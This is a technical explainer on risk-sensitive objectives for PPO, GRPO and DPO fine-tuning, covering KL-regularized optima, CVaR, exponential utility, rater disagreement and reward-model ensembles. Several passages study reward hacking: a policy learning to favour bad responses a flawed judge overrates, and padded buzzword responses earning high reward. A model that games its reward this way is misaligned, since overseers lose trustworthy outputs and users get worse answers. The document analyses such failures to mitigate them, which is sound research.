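# Risk-sensitive reward objectives in PPO, GRPO and DPO training

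## The three training loops and the reward distributions they see

Developers usually finish training a large language model by having it write responses, grading them, and using an optimizer to make highly graded responses more likely. The grade, called the reward r, may come from a reward model, which is a second network fitted to human judgments, or from a program that checks an answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise (a verifiable reward). The model being trained is called the policy, π, and it defines a probability distribution over responses y for every prompt x. Because the policy samples its responses, even a single prompt yields a distribution of rewards. Standard training raises the mean of that distribution. Risk-sensitive training optimizes a different summary, such as the average of the worst quarter of outcomes, which ranks a policy that is occasionally very bad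 below a consistently decent one with the same mean.

We consider three methods for this stage: proximal policy optimization (PPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO differs from the description above because it uses human choices between two responses and never computes a grade.

A recurring example is a prompt with four possible responses. Before this stage of training, the model produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Their rewards are −3, 0, 1 and 2. They could be a harmful reply, a useless one, a decent one and an excellent one.

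### The KL-regularized objective

A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which its makers fitted it, so a policy that chases reward without restraint soon leaves the region where the reward means anything. Trainers therefore freeze a copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting objective as

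maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π/π_ref), and β sets the price. The best policy has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum is β log Z(x) and π* alone attains it. Physicists and control theorists knew this formula long before, and as Dymetman remarks, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

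In the example with β = 1, the four probabilities move from 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 to roughly 0.002, 0.179, 0.487, 0.331, so the harmful response still appears about once in 450 samples. The mean reward rises from 0.3 to 1.14, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.34 from 1.14 gives 0.80, which is log Z. With β = 0.1, the excellent response has more than 99.9% of the probability, but no positive β makes the harmful response's probability exactly zero.

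### PPO: a critic supplies the comparison

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, applied it to text. Each prompt starts a new episode, which ends after the model responds and the reward model returns one number.

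In each PPO step, the current policy, saved as π_old, generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model gives each response a score r. Implementations add r to the last token's reward and subtract β log(π/π_ref) from every token's reward, so the rewards over a response sum to r − β log(π/π_ref), the KL-penalized reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a setup of this kind with β fixed at 0.05, or at 0.0325 for larger reward models.

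The next step is to compute the advantage, the number that multiplies a response's log-probability gradient. A second network, called the critic or value function, predicts the remaining reward, and the advantage is the actual outcome minus this prediction. If the critic correctly predicts an average reward of 0.3 for our example prompt, the four responses receive advantages of −3.3, −0.3, 0.7 and 1.7, ignoring KL penalties. Implementations compute an advantage for each token, since the critic's prediction can change as the response is generated.

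The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits. Let ρ be the ratio π/π_old for a token and A its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

typically with ε = 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become 1.2 times as likely as before, pushing it further brings no gain; for a token with negative advantage the gain stops at 0.8. The clipping allows several gradient passes over one batch. In the tests of Schulman and colleagues on seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best fixed KL penalty 0.72, and training with no restraint −0.39. (The KL penalty in that comparison measured distance from π_old, the policy one step earlier, and has a different job from the penalty toward π_ref.)

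Schulman and colleagues call PPO's clipped objective "pessimistic" because it gives a conservative estimate of how much a large update would improve the policy. PPO in this form still maximizes the mean reward, so it is risk-neutral rather than risk-averse.

### GRPO: the other responses supply the comparison

A critic is usually a network about as large as the policy, which costs memory, and it has to make predictions at every token although only the last one earns a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to do without it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of G responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, and the advantage of response i is

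A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token of the response gets that same advantage, and the clipped update is the same as in PPO. The KL penalty moves from the reward to the loss, where the nonnegative estimator π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 approximates it at each token. *DeepSeekMath* used G = 64 and β = 0.04. Groups tend to be large because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the advantage depends only on how a response compares with the others in its group.

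Suppose a group of four contains each of the example's responses once. The group mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.60, 0, 0.53 and 1.07. A well-trained critic would give the useless reply an advantage of −0.3, but here it gets 0 because the harmful reply pulled the group mean below the policy's true mean. GRPO's advantages therefore depend on which responses are sampled, and larger groups reduce this variation.

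With verifiable rewards, the group mean is the share of correct answers. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this share as a running estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly. When all G answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL term to the policy gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight different prompts carry, which affects risk in ways that need separate treatment.

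### DPO: a fixed set of choices replaces the rewards

DPO starts from pairs. Someone has read two responses to a prompt and preferred one, y_w, to the other, y_l. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of such choices, holds that the probability of preferring one response is σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ is the logistic function; a reward gap of 1 translates into a 73% chance of winning. Ordinary practice would fit a reward model to the pairs and hand it to PPO. Rafailov and colleagues instead turn the closed-form optimum around and solve it for the reward:

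r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward constant Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one subtracts. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The implicit reward is r = β log(π/π_ref). One step of DPO takes a batch of stored pairs, computes the log-probabilities of both responses under π and π_ref, and takes a gradient step that makes y_w more likely and y_l less likely. Each pair is weighted by σ(r(y_l) − r(y_w)). At the start, when π = π_ref, the weight is one half for every pair. It then shrinks for pairs the policy already orders correctly and grows for those it gets wrong. At the optimum of our example with β = 1, the excellent response has an implicit reward of 1.20 and the decent one 0.20. The gap of 1 equals the true difference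 in reward.

DPO trains on recorded preferences between pairs of responses. It uses no critic or explicit reward model, and the policy generates nothing during training. PPO and GRPO can obtain several rewards for a prompt, and a risk objective can act on them directly. In DPO, any risk sensitivity has to come from the shape of the loss or the choice of pairs.

### Risk functionals on the four responses

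A risk functional turns a distribution of rewards into one number to maximize. The table applies the commonly used functionals to the example under the reference policy.

| Functional | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[r] | 0.30 |
| Quantile (value-at-risk), α = 0.25 | smallest z with P(r ≤ z) ≥ α | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | maximum over η of η − E[max(η − r, 0)]/α | −1.20 |
| Exponential utility, λ = −1 | (1/λ) log E[exp(λr)] | −0.94 |
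| Exponential utility, λ = 1 | the same formula | 0.80 |
| Mean minus c standard deviations, c = 1 | E[r] − c · sd(r) | −0.97 |

Each value is a certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed reward that has the same value under the functional as the policy's random reward. Sampling from this policy is equivalent to a guaranteed reward of 0.30 under the mean and −1.20 under CVaR.

CVaR, or conditional value-at-risk, is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.25, the harmful reply (reward −3) contributes 0.10 of the probability and the useless reply (reward 0) contributes the remaining 0.15, so CVaR is (0.10 × −3 + 0.15 × 0)/0.25 = −1.2. The threshold η that attains the maximum is a 0.25-quantile, here 0. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst reward as α shrinks.

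The exact definition of CVaR matters because rewards often take few distinct values. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both define it as the mean of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile. In the example, that definition includes all of the useless reply's probability, so it averages over the worst half of the distribution instead of the worst quarter and gives −0.6. Liu and colleagues nevertheless train with the formula in the table, which gives −1.2. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) had already shown, for finance, that the two versions agree when outcomes are continuous but can differ when single outcomes carry probability. The conditional mean then jumps as α changes. In the example, raising α from 0.10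 to 0.11 moves it from −3 to −0.6, while CVaR moves from −3 to −2.73. The problem is worse with verifiable rewards. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time and α is 0.5, the conditional mean is 0.6, the same as the ordinary mean, so the objective is no longer risk-averse; CVaR is 0.2. Acerbi and Tasche also show that the average of the worst ⌊αn⌋ of n samples converges to CVaR as n grows, so a group of 64 responses gives a usable estimate at α = 0.25 from its worst 16.

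Exponential utility, also called entropic risk, has no threshold. It reweights all outcomes smoothly, toward the low ones if λ is negative and toward the high ones if λ is positive. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) traces its use to Howard and Matheson in 1972. As λ approaches 0, it becomes the mean. As λ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the worst reward, and in our example it is already −2.77 at λ = −10. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives these limits and a familiar approximation between them, the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, which is exact for normally distributed rewards. Because the rewards in our example are skewed, the approximation gives −0.51 at λ = −1, where the true value is −0.94. At λ = −10 it gives −7.75, which is below any reward the policy can receive. For positive λ, exponential utility is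 linked to the KL-regularized objective because β log Z(x) is the exponential utility of the reference policy with λ = 1/β, so the 0.80 in the table is the same 0.80 as before.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean is easy to compute, but it is known to penalize the policy for unusually high rewards. If the excellent response earned a reward of 12 instead of 2, the mean would rise to 1.3, but the standard deviation would rise to 3.74 and the score would fall from −0.97 to −2.44. CVaR at 0.25 would stay at −1.2.

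*CurveRL* (2026), a study of how to weight prompts in reasoning training, argues that the choice among these functionals reflects the designer's attitude to risk, and that no utility is better than another except for a specific design objective.

### Three sources of spread

The spread discussed so far is response-level spread, which comes from sampling responses to a single prompt. Rewards also vary for two other reasons.

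Raters disagree about the same response (rater-level spread). The labelers who produced the training data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after screening and detailed instructions. Some of the disagreement comes from error or fatigue, and some from differences in taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too long, and that there may be no single correct preference to recover. Reward models add a related uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that identically configured reward models score inconsistently. More data should narrow the gap between such models, but asking more people won't remove differences in taste.

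Rewards also vary from prompt to prompt (prompt-level spread). A policy may do well on recipes and badly on requests that border on abuse, or solve every easy problem and no hard ones.

"Risk-averse training" means something different for each source of variation. The example below has two equally common prompts, two equally likely responses to each prompt, and two raters for each response, for eight ratings in total. Policies A, B and C each receive four ratings of 0 and four of 2. The CVaR columns use α = 0.5, so each value is based on the worse of two items and averaged over everything else.

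| Policy | Where its ratings differ | Mean | CVaR over responses | CVaR over raters | CVaR over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | between the two responses to each prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | between the two raters of each response | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | between the two prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | nowhere; every rating is 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A trainer who applies CVaR over responses should replace A with the duller policy D, but not B or C. A trainer who applies it over raters should replace only B, and one who applies it over prompts should replace only C. Pooling the eight ratings does not distinguish between A, B and C, because all three then score 0.

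The published methods apply risk measures to different reward distributions. Liu and colleagues take CVaR across the responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) also works within each prompt but uses exponential utility. *CurveRL* applies exponential utility across prompts, and a stronger setting shifts weight toward prompts the model rarely solves. Hahami and colleagues apply exponential utility to the uncertain score of a single response.

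Two papers describe the same method differently. Chaudhary and colleagues compute CVaR over a batch of responses to many prompts, which is intended to focus training on hazardous prompts with the worst returns. Liu and colleagues, summarizing that work, write its objective as a CVaR within each prompt. The two objectives would treat policy C in opposite ways.

### When the functional makes no difference

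Suppose each response has a fixed reward, there is no KL penalty, and the policy can take any distribution over responses. Then putting all probability on the best response maximizes every functional in the table. In the example, each functional equals 2 under that policy. No policy can do better, because the mean, the quantile, CVaR and exponential utility with either sign of λ cannot exceed the largest possible reward, and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation is at most the mean.

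Two small qualifications apply. Policies can tie under the quantile objective, because any policy that gives the best response more than 75% of the probability has a 0.25-quantile of 2, whatever it does the rest of the time. And a risk-seeking trainer, who adds the standard deviation instead of subtracting it, can score higher by keeping a bad response. With 15% on the harmful reply and 85% on the excellent one, the mean plus one standard deviation is 3.04, compared with 2 for always giving the excellent reply.

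A risk objective therefore changes the ideal policy only where one of the three assumptions fails, and in practice all three do. The KL penalty keeps some probability on the harmful reply, and how much depends on the risk functional and on whether it is applied to the reward before or after the KL penalty is subtracted. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so improving its responses to one prompt can worsen its responses to another. The reward of a response may itself be uncertain, and then which response is best can depend on the objective. If half the raters give a response 4 and half give it −1, its mean is 1.5 and its CVaR at α = 0.5 is −1. A response that every rater scores 1 has a lower mean but a higher CVaR.

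## Turning several ratings of one response into one reward

When several people rate the same response, the trainer has to combine their ratings into one reward, usually by averaging them. A risk-averse trainer can instead compute a certainty equivalent of each response's ratings before the policy update.

Suppose five raters score two responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. All five give response A a 4. Four give response B a 5, and the fifth gives it a 1.

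| Functional | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4.2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 4 | 2.6 |
| Exponential utility, λ = −1 | 4 | 2.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.25 | 4 | 5 |

Slight risk aversion is enough to rank A first. Any λ below about −0.14 is sufficient, as is CVaR at any α below 0.8 or a penalty of more than one eighth of a standard deviation. The quantile is less predictable. When one rater in five objects, the 0.25-quantile of B's ratings is 5, so using it favors B more strongly than using the mean does, but the 0.2-quantile is only 1.

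*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies exponential utility to raters in this way to choose among responses that a model has already written. It also shows that, for negative λ, the functional equals the minimum, over all reweightings of the raters, of the reweighted mean plus 1/|λ| times the KL divergence from equal weights. For B at λ = −1, the minimizing weights put 93% on the fifth rater. The functional therefore guards against people like this objector being more common among the eventual users than on the panel.

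### Why the training loop does not change

The certainty equivalent, r̃(x, y), replaces r in the KL-regularized objective, so the reward term is the sum of π(y|x) r̃(x, y) over responses. This term is linear in the policy, as it is with the mean, because r̃ depends only on the ratings of y and not on how often the policy produces y. The best policy is again proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r̃(x, y)/β).

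*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) treats this form as the common target of PPO and DPO, whatever the reward. Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, equally often. At β = 1, the best policy produces B 55% of the time under the mean, 19% under exponential utility and 5% under CVaR. A tail measure over the policy's own responses is not linear in this sense, because the policy determines which responses fall in the tail.

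In PPO, r̃ replaces the reward-model score, and the critic learns to predict it. GRPO computes the group mean and standard deviation from r̃_1 to r̃_G, so a penalty common to the whole group cancels when the mean is subtracted. DPO needs pairs, so the trainer randomly labels A the winner with probability σ(r̃(A) − r̃(B)) and B otherwise. Under exponential utility this probability is 81%, although the raters' own votes would favor B by four to one. At the optimum, the implicit rewards of A and B then differ by 1.46, the gap in the table. Labeling A the winner every time would lose the size of this gap, because no finite gap gives a win probability of 1.

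Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, obtain a worst-case reward without fitting a reward model. They split the preference data into disjoint subsets and train an ensemble of DPO-style policies, one on each subset. Each policy supplies an implicit reward, and the lowest one goes into the KL-regularized objective. The reference policy cancels out, so the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member assigns it, after a correction for each member and prompt. Ignoring the correction, suppose two members give three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.3, 0.6. The minima are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the combined policy gives the middle response 60% of the time, although neither member ranks it first. To sample from this policy,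 they draw a response from one member and accept it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's own probability. In this example they accept half of the draws, and sampling takes longer on prompts where the members disagree more. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and good results on a fourth with 34 billion.

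### Where the distribution of ratings comes from

During PPO or GRPO, the policy writes new responses that no person has read, so a model has to rate them in place of the panel. The model can predict each rater's scores separately. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), the winning entry in a competition on modeling annotator disagreement, does this by showing a language model examples of a rater's earlier scores, and then pools the predictions into a distribution. A trainer can also use several language models as judges.

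A reward-model ensemble is another option. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) train five reward models on the same preference data and score each response by the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The models differ only in their random seed, which changes the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

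A single network can also output a whole distribution. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, fit one to ordinary pairwise choices. Their first version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. When y_w beats y_l, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ_w − μ_l) / √(s_w² + s_l²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A large s flattens a response's predicted win rates toward one half, which is how the network can fit a response that divides its judges. The second version assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of scores and trains on the chance that a draw from the winner's distribution exceeds a draw from the loser's, with ties counting half. In the first version, multiplying every μ and s by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged. The unit of reward is therefore arbitrary, and λ and β have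 to be set relative to it.

Quantile regression is possible if the data contain numerical ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pinball loss to train a reward model that outputs quantiles at several levels. The loss for the output at level p is p for each point by which a rating exceeds it and 1 − p for each point by which a rating falls short. On B's five ratings at p = 0.1, an output of 1 has a loss of 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 and an output of 5 has a loss of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the model learns to output 1. At p = 0.5 the losses are 8 and 2, so it learns to output 5. Averaging the outputs for levels below α approximates CVaR, but Pan and colleagues use the median as the reward and the width of an interval between quantiles as a measure of unreliability.

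The reward depends on the shape of the predicted distribution as well as its mean and standard deviation. A normal distribution with B's mean and standard deviation has an exponential utility of 2.92 at λ = −1 and a CVaR of 1.96 at α = 0.2, compared with 2.54 and 1 for B's actual ratings. Real disagreement may often look more like B than like a normal distribution. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets with repeated human annotations and found that disagreement was often clustered or polarized.

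### What pairwise choices leave out

An ordinary reward model trained on choices does not recover the raters' mean rating either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture, it ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. If the five raters choose between A and B, four choose B. Four would still choose B if the fifth rated it −20 instead of 1, although B's mean would then be 0.

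The two rankings agree when the raters' deviations from the mean have the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. But no procedure is guaranteed to recover the mean-based ranking from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training therefore removes the information, even though this greatly harms the poorer students and only slightly benefits the majority.

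Distributional preference learning has part of this difficulty too, because it must infer how strongly a rater objected from patterns of wins and losses and an assumed shape for the distribution. Numerical ratings are better evidence for a tail measure over raters.

### Penalizing a reward model's ignorance

With enough data, the members of an ensemble would all predict about 4.2 for responses like B, even though the raters would still be split four to one. The s in distributional preference learning reflects the raters' split, so it persists even with unlimited data. Pan and colleagues' interval widths can combine rater disagreement with gaps in what the network has learned, because any feature of a response that the network fails to pick up also widens the interval.

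The argument for penalizing uncertainty about the true reward is that optimization favors responses whose reward is overestimated. In a setting like those Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze, suppose a model gives a bad response 1% of the time. The true reward is 0 for good responses and −1 for bad ones, but an automated judge scores the good ones correctly and the bad ones +1. The judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.04, yet at β = 0.1 the optimal policy for this judge gives a bad response 99.6% of the time. A penalty on ensemble variance helps if the ensemble's members disagree about the bad responses, but not if they all make the same mistake. In that case the trainer needs new human labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose collecting them on outputs that optimization against the judge could favor, because typical outputs rarely reveal the error.

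Coste and colleagues tested the ensemble penalties on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and treated its scores as the true scores. In one condition, they randomly flipped 25% of its preference labels before training the smaller reward models. With these noisy labels, PPO against a single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to stop the true score from falling late in training, and the policy improved much less as a result. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough when the reward was the lowest of five scores, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance, but neither penalty was enough without a KL term. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 samples instead of training the policy, the plain ensemble mean still led to overoptimization under noisy labels, while both penalized scores avoided it. Because the flipped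 labels were errors, the experiment supports penalizing disagreement that comes from the reward models' lack of knowledge, but it doesn't test whether to penalize disagreement that reflects differences of taste.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes ensembles for the extra memory and computation they need to score responses. Using small adapters on a shared network reduces the resources needed to train the members, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such methods still require several training and inference runs. In image generation, a method called GARDO also penalizes rewards with high uncertainty, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026).

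Some recent methods for GRPO use uncertainty to shrink a response's advantage instead of lowering its reward. Pan and colleagues describe a group of four in which a padded, buzzword-filled response scores 20 and a good one scores 8. The group mean is 9, so the padded response gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. To correct this, they estimate how much of the group's variance is noise and multiply each advantage by a weight that shrinks as that response's interval widens. But the group mean still includes the 20. If the noise variance were 100 for the padded response and 1 for the others, their formula would give the padded response +0.40 and the good one −0.22, so training would still make the good response less likely. Computing a certainty equivalent before the group mean avoids this. If it lowered the 20 to 5, the mean would fall to 5.25 and the good response would get a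 positive advantage.

Their experiments test whether the intervals identify trustworthy predictions. On the half of test responses with the narrowest intervals, their method explained a 0.543 share of the variance on HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, compared with 0.527 for the best competing method. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the shares were 0.985 and 0.955. They leave broader tests of online training to future work, so their claim that the method reduces reward hacking still needs support.

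In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained policies using two language models as judges, which scored each response from a 4-billion-parameter model against a written rubric, with a group size of G = 8. When the two ratings differed by more than a threshold (1.2 points on a five-point scale for the medical training), the trainer replaced the response's reward with the group mean, which makes its advantage zero. The reward also weighted each judge by 1/(1 + variance), using the variance of the probabilities the judge assigned to the possible ratings. For example, a judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets weight 1, and a judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 has a mean rating of 3 and gets weight 0.2. Their combined rating is 3.83, whereas a risk-averse reward would have moved toward 1.

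On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the full method scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge and 0.330 for the method without the dropping step. Another pair of judges scored 0.296 and 0.338 individually. Averaging their ratings gave 0.307, and dropping contested responses raised that to 0.347. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the gain from 0.406 to 0.412 was not statistically significant across five training runs. When the dropping threshold was varied on a HealthBench subset, the score was 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of responses dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. This uneven pattern could easily reflect variation between training runs.

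### Penalizing disagreement among people

Methods often treat disagreement among raters as noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, gives less weight to comparisons on which annotators disagree. This makes sense if the minority is mistaken, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that their own filter may discard a case in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. CVaR over raters would keep that case and lower the response's reward.

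Siththaranjan and colleagues tested risk aversion of this kind on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained the reward model on both halves without labels showing which was which. They then counted how often it scored the harmful response higher in pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The risk-averse score was the 0.01-quantile.

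| Reward model | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Grid of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

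Both distributional models did worse than the standard one until the quantile was applied, so the best result, 13.4%, should be compared with the standard model's 25.1%. No policy was trained on these rewards. The spread came from two labeling instructions, and a low score under one of them usually meant the response was harmful, which is the most favorable case for a penalty.

The human study by Zou and colleagues is closer to the five-rater example. For each prompt, one set of raters was used to choose among candidate responses and a separate set to evaluate the choice. Choosing the response with the highest estimated mean gave an average human score of 7.56, and an average of 6.73 over the worst 10% of prompts. Choosing by exponential utility raised these scores to 7.84 and 7.36. A variant that chooses the least contested response among those within a small margin of the best utility scored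 8.08 and 7.62. Its gains grew with disagreement. In the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, it improved the mean by 0.125 and tied on 80 of 100 prompts. In the fifth with the most, it improved the mean by 1.037, with 51 wins and 4 losses.

The rise in the mean is surprising, because a trainer who knew every candidate's true mean could not raise the average by choosing on any other basis. The baseline's estimates must therefore have been inaccurate, and part of the benefit of penalizing disagreement probably comes from correcting those errors, by avoiding candidates that the first set of scores overrated.

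When they have no human ratings, Zou and colleagues reword each response several times and measure how much a reward model's score varies across the versions. This spread had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for mean reward and length. They recommend it only for screening. DARC does not change the model's weights, so it remains unknown whether a policy trained on the same certainty equivalents would keep the gains.

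### The objection from minority preferences

A penalty on disagreement can suppress answers that a minority values. Suppose two raters give a response 5 and three give it 2, while all five give a blander response 3. The first response has the higher mean, 3.2 to 3. But it scores only 2 under CVaR at α = 0.2, 2.48 under exponential utility at λ = −1, and 1.73 under the mean minus one standard deviation. The blander response scores 3 under all three, so it gets the higher reward.

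Part of the problem arises only with the standard deviation, which counts unusually high ratings against a response. If one rater gives a response 5 and the other four give it 3, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives 2.6, which is lower than the bland response's score. For the same ratings, CVaR gives 3 and exponential utility gives 3.19.

An ordinary reward model is not neutral either. In the Pell Grant example, it favors leaving out information whose absence harms a minority of students. CVaR over users would restore that information because those students are the lower tail. Risk aversion protects minorities whom a response would serve badly, but it discounts minorities whom a response would delight. It also gives the harshest rater something close to a veto, and Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be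 dangerous.

The penalty is easiest to defend when low ratings reflect harm and one response has to serve all users. It mostly makes responses bland when the ratings reflect taste, and learning which users want which answer would be better. Zou and colleagues leave such user-specific risk control to future work.

### Small panels and uneven scales

Small panels of raters overestimate CVaR on average. Suppose 20% of the population would rate B at 1 and the rest would rate it at 5, so its true CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1. A random panel of five contains no objectors 33% of the time, and the estimate is then 5. The estimate averages 2.31 with five raters and still averages 1.70 with twenty. The bias arises because CVaR is a maximum over η, and the maximum of a noisy average tends to be too high. Exponential utility is also biased upward, averaging 3.15 for panels of five when the true value is 2.54.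 A policy trained on such estimates will tend to favor responses whose objectors happened not to be on the panel.

The mean is easier to estimate. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that the average of m annotators' votes is unbiased and that its variance falls as 1/m. Zou and colleagues subtract a margin from the sample mean to obtain a lower bound on the true mean. This margin is proportional to the standard deviation and shrinks as raters are added, whereas the variance penalty implicit in exponential utility remains because it reflects an attitude to risk. Even this bound needs a large panel to be useful. For B's five ratings, the underlying inequality gives a lower bound of −6.6 at 95% confidence, on a scale that starts at 1. With a hundred ratings in the same proportions, the bound is 3.4.

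Raters also use scales differently. If the fifth rater gives most responses a 1, B's low CVaR reflects that rater's habits more than B's quality. Standardizing each rater's scores removes such habits, but it also removes real differences in how much people care, which the Pell Grant example depends on. Nor does it correct for a rater whose standards drift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that this happens when annotation conditions change.

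The unit of the ratings matters most for exponential utility. Adding a constant to every rating adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent, but doubling every rating has the same effect as doubling λ. On a scale from 2 to 10, B's certainty equivalent at λ = −1 is 3.61, or 1.80 on the original scale instead of 2.54. CVaR and the mean minus a standard deviation only double, so doubling β as well leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Zou and colleagues rescale the scores within each prompt before combining reward models with different scales.

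## Combining a risk objective with the KL penalty

When a risk functional applies to the policy's own responses, the trainer can subtract the KL penalty from each reward before applying the functional, or subtract it from the result afterward. The order makes no difference if the functional is the mean, but with CVaR the two orders lead to very different policies.

### What the duality implies about risk attitude

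The maximum of the ordinary objective is the exponential utility of the reference policy at λ = 1/β:

max over π of E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. In the four-response example with β = 1 it is 0.80, against a mean reward of 0.30. Spread in the reference policy's rewards adds value because training can select among the responses. If every response earned 0.30, there would be nothing to select and the value would be 0.30.

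This doesn't make the trained policy risk-seeking, because ordinary training is unaffected by uncertainty that the policy cannot influence. Suppose the excellent reply earns 0 or 4 with equal probability instead of a certain 2. Its mean is still 2, so ordinary training produces the same policy and the same value, 0.80. A risk-seeking evaluator with λ = 1 that took this randomness into account would raise the value of the reference policy from 0.80 to 1.45.

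*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) gives the duality for both signs of λ. When λ is negative, the dual is the same worst-case minimum that Zou and colleagues use for raters, but taken over distributions q of the policy's responses. When λ is positive, the minimum becomes a maximum and the KL term is subtracted. In both cases π is fixed and the KL term measures how far q departs from it, whereas KL-regularized training fixes the reference policy and changes π.

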